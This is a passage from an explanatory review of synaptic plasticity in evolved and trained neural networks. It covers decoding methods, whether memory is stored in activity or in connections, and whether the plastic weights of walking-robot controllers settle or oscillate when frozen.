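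Plasticity also gives a network far more room for storage, because it has 5,625 plastic weights but only 75 neuron activities. To test whether this alone explained the advantage, Miconi evolved networks in which only the connections among 10 neurons were plastic. These neurons included the two output neurons but none that received the stimuli. The networks had 100 plastic weights and 75 activities, or 175 numbers for storing information, close to the 150 of the large network without plasticity. With the starting coefficients raised from 0.5 to 1.5, they still learned the tasks they had evolved with and the withheld task, though less efficiently and more erratically. When only the connections between the two output neurons were plastic, performance on the withheld task stayed at chance.

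Learning can therefore work when fewer than 2% of the connections change during a lifetime. Much of such a network's ability to remember and combine the stimuli must come from its inherited weights. With only 100 plastic weights, it would be far easier to analyse than the full network, but Miconi used it only as a control.

Another control replaced evolution with one very long lifetime. A network with random fixed weights went through 1,000 tasks, keeping its plastic weights from one task to the next. It performed poorly overall and at chance on the same-or-different task. Miconi concludes that the basic components do not form a successful learning system unless evolution shapes them.

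That conclusion needs qualifying because the comparison was uneven. Evolution used 3.3 million lifetimes (1,650 generations of 1,000 networks, with two lifetimes each). The networks from 2017 learned the mirror-image task without any evolution, but they were larger, practised only one task and had more than 400 trials. Their rule also compared each reward with the recent average for the same pair of stimuli. Evolution therefore isn't necessary for learning a task of this kind, though it may have been necessary for a small network to learn quickly under the simpler rule.

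### How cross-temporal decoding works

The plastic weights change only at the end of a trial, so during the trial the network has to hold and combine the stimuli in its activity. To follow this process, Miconi used cross-temporal decoding, a standard method in neuroscience. It shows when activity carries a piece of information and whether the same pattern of activity carries it throughout. For the question of whether the stimuli match, the procedure is:

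1. Run a trial in 250 copies of the network and record the activity of every neuron at each step. Set aside 125 of the copies for testing.
2. Choose a time t1. In the other 125 copies, average the activity at t1 separately for matching and non-matching stimuli. This gives one typical pattern for each answer.
3. Choose a time t2. For each test copy, correlate its activity at t2 with the two typical patterns, and take the better match as the guess.
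4. Note the share of correct guesses, then repeat the procedure for every combination of t1 and t2.

With 50 steps in a trial, this gives a grid of 2,500 accuracies, where 50% is chance. *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, which applies the method to brain recordings, distinguishes diagonal decoding (t1 = t2) from off-diagonal decoding (t1 ≠ t2). High accuracy on the diagonal means the information is present at that moment, and high accuracy off the diagonal means the pattern that carried it at t1 also carries it at t2. According to *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory*, a stable code therefore produces a rectangular block of high accuracy, while a changing code produces only a band along the diagonal.

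For example, suppose neuron A is active for matching stimuli at 600 milliseconds and neuron B is active for them at 800. A decoder trained at either time works at that time but performs at chance at the other. If neuron A is instead active for differing stimuli at 800 milliseconds, the decoder trained at 600 is wrong more often than right at 800.

In the networks that Miconi trained in 2017, information about the first stimulus persisted while the pattern of activity that carried it changed. When the decoder was trained and tested at the same point in the trial, it could identify the first stimulus throughout the first 800 milliseconds. When it was trained during the first stimulus and tested during the second, it did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

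Single entries in the grid are noisy. With 125 test copies, guessing would give accuracies between about 41% and 59% in 95% of entries, so about 125 of the 2,500 entries would fall outside that range by chance. Bands and blocks are therefore much better evidence than isolated entries.

### What the decoder found

Miconi decoded the answer and each stimulus's identity before and after evolution, on the first and last trials of a lifetime spent on the withheld task.

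| | Before evolution | After evolution, first trial | After evolution, last trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the stimuli match | Not reliably present at any time | Present | Present, with a stable code around the response period |
| Identity of each stimulus | Present to some extent, but unstable and brief | Present | Present, but perhaps less reliable in the response period |

The result for the first trial after evolution is the most informative. At that point the plastic weights are still zero and no reward has arrived, so the network has received no information about which task it is performing, but its activity already contains the answer.

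The decoder's success shows that the inherited weights already combine the two stimuli nonlinearly before any lifetime learning. A network could remember both stimuli by adding one activity pattern for the first to another for the second, but matching and non-matching pairs would then have the same average activity, by the same arithmetic that prevents a single neuron from solving the task. The decoder compares only these averages, so it would do no better than chance.

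Miconi points out that this information was not part of the evolutionary training. The other tasks may have favoured it indirectly, although this explanation is untested. Eight of the 14 require a different response to one pair of stimuli than to the other three. A neuron that becomes active only when both stimuli are 1 would help with some of these tasks. It would also be active for one of the two matching pairs and neither of the others, so its activity would carry some information about whether the stimuli match.

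Over the network's lifetime, the code for the answer becomes stable around the response period. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it may seem, because the recorded activity includes the two output neurons. In a network that has learned the task, one has to be more active for matching stimuli and the other for non-matching ones. We should therefore expect some stable code around the response period in any network that answers correctly, however it computes the answer.

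The encoding of each stimulus's identity shows no such gain and, if anything, becomes slightly less reliable during the response period. Miconi considers this expected of learning suited to the task, since the correct response depends only on whether the stimuli match.

### Interventions on the finished network

These findings fit a simple account in which the inherited weights produce different activity for matching and non-matching stimuli, and learning connects this difference to the right output neurons. The network with only 10 plastic neurons fits it too. But decoding only shows when the answer becomes available. It doesn't show how the weight changes lead the network to use that answer, and the same recordings could come from a network in which learning reorganised activity throughout.

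Deciding between these possibilities would require intervening on the finished network, and Miconi reports no such intervention. For the controls, Miconi changed the design or the training procedure and started again with new networks. These controls show what this kind of network needs to become a good learner, but not how the recorded network performs the task.

There is not even a basic test of where that network stores what it has learned. The reset before each lifetime erases both the plastic weights and the activity, so it can't separate their contributions. Setting only the plastic weights to zero after the last trial would separate them.

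A more specific test would keep the learned changes in the 140 connections that lead into the two output neurons and erase those in the other 4,760. If the network could still distinguish same from different, learning would mainly have connected existing activity to the response. If it could not, the changes elsewhere would be part of the mechanism.

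## Whether a memory is held in activity or in connections

A plastic network can store information in its activity or in its plastic weights, and we can't tell which from its behaviour. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) trained networks with and without rapidly changing connections to remember an object. Both kinds remembered it even when distracting stimuli appeared in the meantime.

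Some networks learn with weights that never change, and some hold a brief memory entirely in their connections. Both are clear exceptions to the usual assumption that activity holds what a network has just seen, while plastic weights hold what it has learned over its lifetime. Miconi's network may fit that assumption, but the experiments did not test it.

### Learning with fixed weights

Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, evolved small circuits that learn even though their weights stay fixed during their lifetimes. The task is a simplified version of experiments on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that learns which foods it can't eat. A circuit meets two foods, with smells 1 and 2. Only the first is edible in environment A, and only the second in environment B. The circuit smells a food, opens or closes its mouth, and after a delay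 receives a positive signal if it chose correctly or a negative one if not. The environment sometimes switches without warning, so the first choice after a switch is bound to be wrong.

A circuit that can already act correctly in both environments only has to remember which one it is in. A positive signal means that it should carry on as before, and a negative signal means that it should change over. Each neuron follows the equation

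τ · dy/dt = −y + Σ w · σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + s · S + r · R

y is the neuron's state, and dy/dt is how fast that state changes. The sum runs over all the neurons in the circuit. For each neuron j, w is the fixed weight of its connection to this neuron, and σ turns its state plus a constant θ into an output between 0 and 1. S and R are the smell and reinforcement signals, and s and r are their fixed weights. The time constant τ ("tau") sets how slowly the neuron responds.

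A single neuron governed by such an equation can hold a memory. Suppose it has a connection to itself with a weight of 10, a θ of −5 and a time constant of 1. Without input, its state stops changing at three values: 0.07, 5 and 9.93. It moves to 0.07 from any state below 5 and to 9.93 from any state above 5. These two values are attractors, and the set of states that lead to an attractor is its basin of attraction. If the neuron is at 0.07 and receives an input of 6 for two time units, its state passes 5 and settles at 9.93 once the input stops. It stays there until an input of about −6 pushes it back. The state therefore shows which input came last, even though the weight never changed.

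The best three-neuron circuit has 21 inherited numbers and works on the same principle, though its dynamics are more complicated. To analyse it, Phattanasri and colleagues held its inputs constant in each of five conditions: no input, each of the two smells, and each of the two reinforcement signals. For each condition, they found every state at which the activity would stop changing. They then followed the activity as a trial moved the circuit from one condition to the next.

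With no input, the circuit has two attractors, one on the left of the plots and one on the right. Its memory of the environment consists in which attractor's basin its activity occupies. Suppose the circuit meets smell 1 in environment A. The activity stays on the right, the mouth opens, and after the positive signal the activity is still in the basin of the right-hand attractor. If the environment then switches to B, smell 1 still makes the mouth open, which is now the wrong response. The negative signal pulls the activity away, and when the signal ends, the activity is in the basin of the left-hand attractor. From there, the same smell sends the activity along a different path, and the mouth stays closed.

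This memory depends on the inputs being brief. The activity has only one attractor under smell 2, and only one under the negative signal. If either input lasted long enough, the activity would end in the same state whatever had happened before, and the circuit would lose its memory. But each input lasts only ten time units, and the path the activity takes in that time depends on where it started.

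Phattanasri and colleagues also sampled the activity at the end of every smell and every signal. The samples formed eight clusters, and the moves between clusters amounted to a finite state machine, a device with a limited number of states and definite rules for moving between them. Two of the eight states are redundant. Without them, the rules are:

| Environment in memory | Smell | Mouth | Memory after positive signal | Memory after negative signal |
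|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Open | A | B |
| A | 2 | Closed | A | B |
| B | 1 | Closed | B | A |
| B | 2 | Open | B | A |

Every successful fixed-weight circuit they evolved reduced to this machine. The machine summarises how the circuits normally operate but does not predict how they would respond to a large disturbance.

Evolution succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with three neurons, 7 of 10 with four, and 8 of 12 with six. The best circuit evolved on sequences of at most eight trials, but it scored 99.97% on sequences of ten and also passed tests on some sequences of up to 50.

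This circuit learns while its weights stay constant, so a flat weight record does not rule out learning. In environment B, the third neuron's output nearly copies that of the neuron controlling the mouth, while in environment A it is nearly the mirror image. Anyone who saw only the activity might wrongly conclude that a connection between the two neurons had changed sign.

Plasticity may still be necessary for other tasks. These circuits had to remember one of two possibilities, whereas the networks that Miconi evolved without plasticity had to learn many tasks and failed at them. Blynel and Floreano had earlier found that fixed-weight and plastic networks performed similarly on two tasks, but that the plastic networks did significantly better when they had to readjust their senses and movements after evolution had ended.

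### Neurons that act as weights, and weights that act as neurons

Two basins of attraction can't store a quantity that varies continuously. Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer (2008) extended the fixed-weight approach to such a quantity in *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*. They evolved networks to associate food with a temperature, which could come from a discrete set or take any value in a range.

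A slowly changing neuron can store a graded memory. Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey (2007), in *Hebbian Learning using Fixed Weight Evolved Dynamical 'Neural' Networks*, found this in a small circuit that behaves as if it had a Hebbian rule. The circuit's fast activity gradually alters its slow activity, which changes how the fast part behaves near its equilibrium points. For example, a neuron with a time constant of 75 moves only about an eighth of the way towards a new value in ten time units. Its output is therefore nearly constant on the timescale of the faster neurons, much like a weight.

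The opposite happened when Phattanasri and colleagues made the connections between neurons plastic. They used a Hebbian rule that strengthens a connection when the outputs of its two neurons differ by less than 0.5 and weakens it when they differ by more. No run with four or five neurons succeeded, and only 2 of 15 with six neurons did. Evolution could have set the learning rates to zero and used the fixed-weight solution, but it never did.

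The best plastic circuit scored 95.4% on sequences of ten trials, and its weights changed constantly. Its learning rates averaged 0.23, which lets the rule move a weight almost two thirds of the way to its upper or lower limit in about 4.5 time units. A trial and the gap after it last 54 to 64 time units, so a weight with that learning rate changes too fast to accumulate information over one trial, let alone several. Phattanasri and colleagues conclude that the plastic weights act something like additional neurons.

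They then capped the learning rates at 0.03 to force a more conventional use of plasticity, and no circuit fully solved the task. The best could adjust to one switch of environment but not to the switch back. With so few successful runs, this is poor evidence about whether plasticity helps in general, but it does show that large weight changes in a recording need not be the long-term memory. In identifying that memory, how long a variable keeps its value matters more than whether it belongs to a neuron or a connection.

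### Swapping one store between trials

Following every equilibrium point becomes impractical in a network of 100 neurons. In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, Masse, Yang and colleagues (2019) instead decoded the memory separately from the neurons' activity and from the connections, then disrupted one while leaving the other intact. Their networks were trained rather than evolved, and the tasks required holding information for about a second.

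The connections between these neurons have short-term synaptic plasticity, modeled on the chemistry of real synapses. When a neuron is active, it uses up some of its transmitter, the chemical that carries its signal, but it also becomes more likely to release what is left. The strength of its outgoing connections is proportional to the amount of transmitter available times the probability of release. The first effect dominates in half of the neurons, so activity weakens their connections, while the second dominates in the rest, so activity strengthens theirs. Either change can last several seconds. The change depends only on the sending neuron, so the rule is not Hebbian, and 100 numbers describe the current state of all the plastic connections.

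In the first task, the network sees a pattern moving in one of eight directions for half a second. After a one-second delay it sees another pattern and has to report whether the two directions match. The 2018 preprint of the study gives results for 20 networks. For time points 10 milliseconds apart, Masse and colleagues trained one decoder to identify the first direction from the activity of the 100 neurons and another to identify it from the 100 synaptic values. The synaptic decoder was perfectly accurate throughout the delay in all 20 networks. By the end of the delay, the activity decoder's accuracy was below 40% in every network, and in 15 of them it was close to the chance level of 12.5%.

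To find out which store the networks used, the researchers restarted each trial at the moment when the second pattern appeared. They did this in three ways:

1. With the activity and synaptic values that the network had at that moment.
2. With the same synaptic values, but with activity shuffled between trials, so that each trial received the activity from another.
3. With the same activity, but with synaptic values shuffled between trials.

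The input was identical each time. Shuffling the values between trials keeps them realistic, since the network did produce them, but breaks their link to the current trial. Suppose the memory is entirely in the synapses and half of the trials are matches. After a synaptic shuffle, the network compares the second pattern with a direction from another trial, and the two agree one time in eight. It answers correctly on 1/8 of the matching trials and 7/8 of the others, so its average is 50%. If the synapses hold nothing the network uses, the shuffle has no effect.

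In 14 of the 15 networks with no detectable memory in their activity, shuffling the activity did not significantly change performance, while shuffling the synaptic values reduced it to chance. Across all 20 networks, decoding was also a good guide to whether a network used its activity as memory. The more accurately a decoder could read the direction from a network's activity, the worse the network did after an activity shuffle (correlation −0.82) and the better after a synaptic shuffle (0.53).

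A shuffle replaces a memory with a wrong one instead of removing it. If both stores contain the same memory, shuffling one gives the network conflicting information. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the network uses the shuffled store, but not that the network would fail without that store. Masse and colleagues also tried removing the memory from activity by setting all activity to zero for the last tenth of a second of the delay, and performance hardly changed.

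Storage in synapses alone worked only for short delays. With delays of 1.5 or 2 seconds, some networks could still do the task without holding the memory in their activity, but with 2.5 seconds none could. The training also favoured synaptic storage, because it penalised high activity. Masse and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that activity uses energy in a real brain. Xiao-Jing Wang, a co-author of the study, has since pointed out that a population of neurons need not fire more in total while holding a memory than at rest, in which case holding a memory in activity uses no extra energy.

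### When the network has to transform the memory

In a second task, the networks had to report whether the second direction was 90° clockwise from the first. Activity held more of the memory than in the first task, despite being penalized, and shuffling either the activity or the synaptic values reduced accuracy in all 20 networks. Masse and colleagues conclude that synapses can hold information without help from activity but cannot manipulate it alone.

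The network nevertheless relied partly on its synapses. Masse and colleagues divided the neurons into four groups, according to whether they excite or inhibit other neurons and whether activity strengthens or weakens their connections. Inhibitory neurons whose connections weaken with activity responded least when the first pattern moved 90° counterclockwise from the direction they responded to most. Because they had responded so little, their connections were still strong when the second pattern arrived. If that pattern moved 90° clockwise from the first, it moved in the direction they responded to most, so they were highly active while their connections were strong and had their greatest effect on the rest of the network. Shuffling this group's synaptic values at the end of the first pattern lowered accuracy more than shuffling any other group's.

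This comes much closer to a mechanism than decoding does, because it identifies the neurons involved and how their connections help perform the comparison. The general conclusion about manipulation is less secure, because it rests on what training happened to produce. Another design or training procedure might yield a network that manipulates a memory in its synapses alone.

Researchers can't run the same test on real brains. In 2018, Masse and colleagues described measuring synaptic strengths during a task as daunting in mice and next to impossible in monkeys. Neuroscientists have had to rely mainly on measurements of activity, and *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (2025) still lists competing models. As evidence that sustained activity plays a causal role, it cites the finding that errors are more likely on trials when this activity is weaker. But a weak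 synaptic trace could cause both the weak activity and the error, so the correlation doesn't show whether the memory is held in activity or in connections.

### A network that can only remember through its connections

Aitken and Mihalas (2023), in *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations*, removed the ambiguity by design. Their multi-plasticity network has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and no recurrent connections, so it cannot pass activity directly from one step to the next. The only thing that carries over is a table of modulations, M, with one entry for each connection from the input to the hidden layer. The equations are

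h(t) = tanh[(W + M(t−1) ⊙ W) x(t)]

M(t) = λ M(t−1) + η h(t) x(t)ᵀ

Here x is the input, h is the activity of the hidden neurons, and W holds the input weights, which stay fixed once gradient descent has trained them. Tanh keeps each activity between −1 and 1. The last term of the second equation multiplies every hidden activity by every input activity, so this is a Hebbian rule. Training also sets the rate η and the decay factor λ, which Aitken and Mihalas normally kept below 0.95. M starts each sequence at zero. M multiplies the fixed weight, whereas Miconi's network adds its plastic part to the fixed weight.

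For example, take a single connection with a fixed weight of 0.5, λ = 0.95 and η = 0.5. An input of 1 gives a hidden activity of 0.46 the first time and 0.55 the second, because M has risen from zero to 0.23 in between. After the second input M is 0.49. Ten steps without input follow. The hidden neuron's activity is zero at every one of them, while M decays to 0.30. When an input of 1 arrives again, the activity is 0.57, compared with 0.46 in a network that has seen nothing. During the gap, a decoder with access to the activity alone would have found no trace of the earlier inputs. (The actual networks receive some noise, so their activity is not exactly zero.)

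The main task was to count evidence. At each step the network received an input that counted towards one of several classes or towards none, and at a final "go" signal it had to output the class with the most evidence. It learned to do this almost perfectly for a wide range of sequence lengths and delays. The equations imply that the go signal can read out the memory of an input only if it activates some of the same input neurons, because an input changes only the connections from the neurons it activates. In these experiments each input was a random pattern of active and inactive neurons, so different inputs usually had some active neurons in common.

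Recurrent networks solve the task with a different kind of attractor. With two classes, their activity stays close to a line of states, each nearly stable. Evidence for either class moves the activity towards that class's end of the line, so the activity's position records the balance of evidence. Without input, the activity stays roughly where it is. With more classes, the line becomes a surface with about one dimension fewer than the number of classes.

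The multi-plasticity network has just one point-like attractor, whatever the task. Without input, M shrinks towards zero, where it holds no memory. The network's memory is its displacement from this attractor, and it lasts long enough to be useful because M decays slowly compared with the length of the task. With λ at 0.95, 36% of the displacement remains after 20 empty steps and 8% after 50. Every entry of M shrinks by the same proportion, so the leading class stays the same, but its margin narrows until noise can hide it.

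Settling into an attractor preserves the memory in the circuits that Phattanasri and colleagues evolved, but erases it in this network. This network can therefore store more than one thing even with a single fixed point.

The multi-plasticity network can count evidence, which is a kind of manipulation, without recurrent activity. But without input it can only multiply M by λ, so it can't rotate or otherwise rearrange a memory during an empty delay. Xiao-Jing Wang objects to purely synaptic accounts of working memory because working memory has to manipulate information when there is no external stimulus, and that objection still applies to this network.

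The limitation comes from leaving out recurrent connections. Cabessa (2019), in *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity*, proved that a recurrent network can store the full state of any computation in its connection strengths. In that construction, activity still causes every change of state.

### Slow drift over a lifetime

The networks in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) have both recurrent activity and plastic weights, and they need memory over a much longer period. Each network controls an agent in a random maze. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings and doesn't know where the goal is, so it explores first, and its later performance depends on what it found.

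All the recurrent and input connections start each lifetime at random and change by the ABCD rule, scaled by a modulatory signal that the network computes itself. Four separate constants for every connection would require a very large genome, so Wang and colleagues build each constant by multiplying one number for the sending neuron by another for the receiving neuron, and an evolution strategy sets these numbers. For 64 neurons connected to another 64, this reduces the inherited constants from 16,384 to 512. In very difficult mazes, plastic networks with about 1,300 inherited parameters outperformed an LSTM with more than 20,000. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, but its weights here were fixed.

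One possible reason is that plastic weights can store more. To look for long-term memory more directly, Wang and colleagues compared how the hidden states (the activities of the recurrent neurons) and the plastic weights move during a lifetime. They distinguished migration, which is movement over the long run, from vibration, which is fluctuation over the short run. A variable that migrates a lot and vibrates little is a plausible long-term store, because it changes with experience but individual moments barely disturb it.

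In a simple version of the two measures, migration is the difference between a variable's average over the first ten steps and its average over the last ten, and vibration is the average size of its change from one step to the next. A neuron that alternates between −0.8 and 0.8 for 100 steps has a vibration of 1.6 and a migration of zero. A weight that starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.004 per step over the same 100 steps has a vibration of 0.004 and a migration of 0.36.

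Wang and colleagues conclude that plasticity may be better suited to long-term memory than recurrence. Slow drift is reasonable evidence for this, since a variable that retains nothing beyond a few steps could not accumulate information about a maze. But a variable can also drift without storing anything useful. If the modulatory signal were constant, the D term of the ABCD rule alone could produce the steady rise in the example. The rise would then be the same in every maze, so the weight would depend on how long the agent had been there but not on where the goal was.

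A lack of drift doesn't rule out memory either. In the fixed-weight circuits that learn about food, activity changes with every smell and signal but has no long-term trend if the environment stays the same. This activity would score high on vibration and low on migration, yet it holds everything the circuit has learned.

Decoding the goal's position from the weights would show whether the drift carries information about the maze. Testing whether the agent uses that information would require an intervention like the shuffle between trials, in which two agents swap plastic weights but keep their own activity. Both agents would have to start with the same random weights. Otherwise each would receive connections that its activity had not developed with, and performance might collapse even if the weights held no memory of the maze. Resetting only the activity, as Miconi and Kay did between trials,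 would be a second check, because any knowledge of the maze that survived would have to be in the weights.

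## Walking robots: weights that settle, weights that oscillate, and what happens when they are frozen

The four-legged robot that Najarro and Risi evolved in simulation starts each run with random weights. It inherits a separate ABCD rule for every connection and never receives a reward signal. It still walks within the first 100 of the run's 1,000 time steps, and its weights keep changing until the end. These changes might adapt the network to the body and the ground, like the slowly drifting weights that may store the layout of a maze. But walking is repetitive, so the weights might also be part of the movement, rising and falling with each stride. Freezing the weights can distinguish these possibilities, and researchers who tried it on different robots got opposite results.

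### Walking from random weights

The robot's network has 28 inputs for the positions and velocities of its body, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and eight outputs that move the joints. It has no recurrent connections, so only the weights carry information from one step to the next. The weights start between −0.1 and 0.1. The evolution strategy scored each set of rules by the average distance two bodies covered, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested the rules on a third body, with a damaged left front leg. For comparison, they used the same strategy to evolve networks whose weights stay fixed while the robot moves.

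| Body | Seen during evolution | Distance, plastic weights | Distance, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The fixed-weight network went 40 to 50% further on the bodies it had evolved with, but it could hardly move the new one. No fixed-weight network from any evolutionary run reached the 100 units that Najarro and Risi required. Some plastic networks did, but their results varied widely. The table gives the best solutions from a single run.

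The fixed-weight network has no memory, so at each step it can respond only to the current readings from the body. The comparison therefore shows that some changing internal state helps with an unfamiliar body, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change, because a recurrent network with fixed weights might have done as well.

### Freezing, zeroing and an apparent attractor

Najarro and Risi then disturbed the plastic quadruped in three ways:

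1. They froze the weights at different moments. After 30 to 80 updates, the weights were good enough for the robot to walk well without further change.
2. They forced all the outputs to 1 for 100 steps, which held the robot in place. It was walking normally again about 50 steps after they let go.
3. They set a third of the weights to zero for one step. Ten steps later the gap was no longer visible in a picture of the weights, and the robot's performance recovered after a brief drop.

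Estimates of the recovery time depend on how one reads the plot. Najarro and Risi write of a few steps, whereas one reviewer of their paper put it at 100 to 200. Some recovery is not surprising, though, since the rules had already built a working network from weights close to zero at the start of the run.

Najarro and Risi used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the path of 12,288 weights. PCA finds the direction along which the recorded weights vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting only the first two or three components reduces the path to a curve in two or three dimensions. The quadruped's weights traced an oscillating curve, while those of a network with random rules showed no apparent structure. They concluded that the evolved rules had created an attractor in weight space, to which the random starting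 weights quickly converged.

Another reviewer found these plots uninformative and asked whether the weights settled at the same values wherever they started. If they did, the rules would be a roundabout way of encoding a fixed set of weights. Najarro and Risi compared two runs and found that the two sets of weights began at right angles and that the angle never fell to zero. The weights therefore do not always settle at the same values, but the comparison does not show whether the remaining difference affects how the robot walks.

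### Soft robots that stop when their weights stop

In *Evolving Hebbian Learning Rules in Voxel-based Soft Robots*, Ferigo, Iacca and colleagues (2022) define "true" learning as a robot's ability to still do the task after its weights are frozen. If the robot can't, the weight changes were only part of how it performed the task.

Ferigo and colleagues simulated two robots made of elastic squares that expand and contract, one with two legs and one shaped like a worm. Both have to cross hilly ground. Every weight starts at zero and changes 60 times a second under its own evolved rule. The researchers saved the weights at every second of a 60-second run, then froze each saved set and tested it in a new run on unfamiliar hills. The robots moved poorly with weights saved in the first few seconds. They moved fast and reliably with weights saved from about 5 seconds on for the worm, and from 10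 to 20 seconds on for the two-legged robot, which met the researchers' criterion for learning.

The weights never settled. By the end of the run, some had reached the hundreds and were still growing, and the neurons' activities had saturated at −1 or 1. Ferigo and colleagues therefore evolved a second set of robots with normalised weights. After each update, they divided the weights entering each neuron by the square root of the sum of their squares, which kept every weight between −1 and 1. These robots were at least as fast as the first set. Their neurons' activity cycled regularly at the frequency of the gait, with a period of about 1.5 seconds in the two-legged robot and 2 seconds in the worm. But when their weights were frozen, the robots barely moved, whichever second of the run the weights came from. Ferigo and colleagues concluded that the changing weights and the soft body worked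 as a single system, so freezing the weights removed part of what produced the movement.

Simple arithmetic shows why normalisation could make this difference. Take two connections in the same layer with weights of 0.05 and −0.05, and suppose that the neurons' activity is such that the rule adds 0.2 to the first and 0.1 to the second at every step. In the normalised version, each update ends by dividing both weights by the larger one. (This is the variant that later studies of walking robots use. It is easier to work out by hand than Ferigo's, and the effect is similar.)

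| Updates | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.05 and −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 and 0.05 | 1 and 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.05 and 0.95 | 1 and 0.44 |
| 100 | 20.05 and 9.95 | 1 and 0.50 |

In both versions, the ratio of the first weight to the second approaches two to one. If the activity then changes and the rule starts adding 0.1 to the first weight and 0.2 to the second, the second weight overtakes the first after 5 updates with normalisation and after 102 without it. It takes longer without normalisation because the new updates have to outweigh everything the weights have accumulated.

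Unnormalised weights depend on the whole run so far. Once they are large, each stride changes them by only a tiny proportion, and the saturated neurons hardly respond to the change. The network then computes almost the same function even though its weights keep growing, so freezing them makes little difference. Normalised weights mostly reflect the last few updates. If the robot's activity rises and falls with each stride, the weights do too, and evolution can produce controllers that depend on this oscillation.

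### Limit cycles in legged robots

Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) moved normalised plastic networks from simulation to real robots, one built like a beetle and one like a gecko. In PCA plots, the weights of a walking robot followed a limit cycle, while weights under unoptimised rules drifted in one direction. When the robot was lifted off the ground, its weights stopped oscillating.

The lifting test, an intervention on the body, shows that the network needs feedback from the legs pushing against the ground to produce the oscillation. The test doesn't show whether the robot needs the oscillation to walk. Finding that out would require freezing the weights while the robot is on the ground, and Leung and colleagues report no such test.

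### Five versions of one network

The most thorough study of the question is *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, by Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026). They varied three features of the plasticity rule and observed how the weights behaved. The first is normalisation, here by the largest weight in each layer. The second is how often the weights change, which can be less often than the network makes decisions about movement. The third is whether the rule uses activity from the current step or an average over several recent steps.

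The main test was HalfCheetah, a standard simulated task in which a two-legged body runs forward in a vertical plane. The network makes 20 decisions a second and has 16 hidden neurons, 368 connections and 1,840 inherited numbers. Each score in the table is the average of 16 evolutionary runs.

| Condition | Normalised | Activity averaged over | Weights change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1 step | Every step | 3,370 |
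| B | Yes | 1 step | Every step | 6,385 |
| C | Yes | 1 step | Every 4th step | 5,056 |
| D | Yes | 10 steps | Every step | 7,240 |
| E | Yes | 10 steps | Every 4th step | 7,394 |

Evolved networks with fixed weights and the same number of inherited parameters scored 3,497, and recurrent ones with fixed weights scored 4,455. A larger network trained with PPO, a gradient-based method, reached 9,645. Normalisation made the biggest difference among the plastic networks. On three other locomotion tasks, the four normalised versions differed much less from one another.

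Dittrich and colleagues then recorded the weights of the best network in conditions A, B and E. In A the weights grew without limit. In B they oscillated for as long as the robot ran. In E they jumped at the start of the run and then stayed almost constant. When the researchers replaced normalisation with Oja's rule, which subtracts more from a connection the larger its weight, the weights stayed bounded but kept drifting, so limiting the weights was not enough to produce either a steady or an oscillating attractor.

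For condition B, they also measured the frequencies at which 30 randomly chosen weights oscillated. The main peaks were at about 4 and 8 cycles per second, the same as in the signals that move the joints. This match is weak evidence that the oscillating weights contribute to the gait, because it would appear even if they were a by-product with no effect on it. If the robot strides four times a second for any reason, its sensors and neurons will vary at that frequency, and the rule will pass the variation on to the weights. The rule also multiplies the activities of two neurons, and the product of two signals at 4 cycles per second has a component at 8.

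When Dittrich and colleagues stopped the weight changes 20 seconds into a run, the robot in condition B could no longer move properly and its reward per step fell sharply. In condition E, the same pause had only a minor effect. The gait in B therefore depends on the oscillating weights. They conclude that in this configuration, evolution tuned a coupled system of oscillating weights and moving body, and did not create a mechanism for learning.

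### Why averaging makes the weights settle

The pause explains what the oscillation in B does, but not why it is missing in E. The length of the averaging window may be the reason. A stride at 4 cycles per second lasts a quarter of a second, or 5 decisions. The 10-step average in condition E therefore covers two complete strides. The ups and downs within each stride cancel, so the rule receives nearly constant activity and adds nearly the same amounts at every update. As in the worked example, normalised weights then settle in proportion to those amounts. An average over 4 steps covers less than one stride and removes only part of the variation.

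Slow updates prevent oscillation in a different way. If the weights change only once a second, they stay constant for about four strides at a time. Changes in the weights then can't help produce each stride, so evolution has to find rules whose weights work while they are constant.

Dittrich and colleagues tested 20 combinations of averaging and update frequency. For each combination, they took three networks from the last generation of each of 16 evolutionary runs and ran each network 30 times. The table gives the percentage of these 1,440 network runs that they classed as converging to a fixed point.

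| Steps averaged | 1 update per second | 5 per second | 10 per second | 20 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 64.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 64.9 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 81.7 | 55.0 | 36.6 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 94.4 | 75.7 | 66.0 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.9 |

Longer averages and slower updates both favour settling, which fits the explanation. Condition B is the top right entry, at 21.4%, and condition E is the 94.4% entry in the column for 5 updates per second. The 1,440 runs behind each figure are not independent, because they come from only 16 evolutionary runs.

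### A lenient threshold

The classification rule counts a run as converged if the average weight change per step after the first 5% of the run is below 90% of the average during that first 5%. This threshold is easy to meet because the early phase includes the jump from small random weights to normalised ones.

Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, so the early phase is the first 50. The first update changes the weights by 8 units, and every later update changes them by 1 unit. The average change is (8 + 49) / 50 = 1.14 in the early phase and 1 later. Since 1 is less than 90% of 1.14, the run counts as converged, although its weights never stop oscillating.

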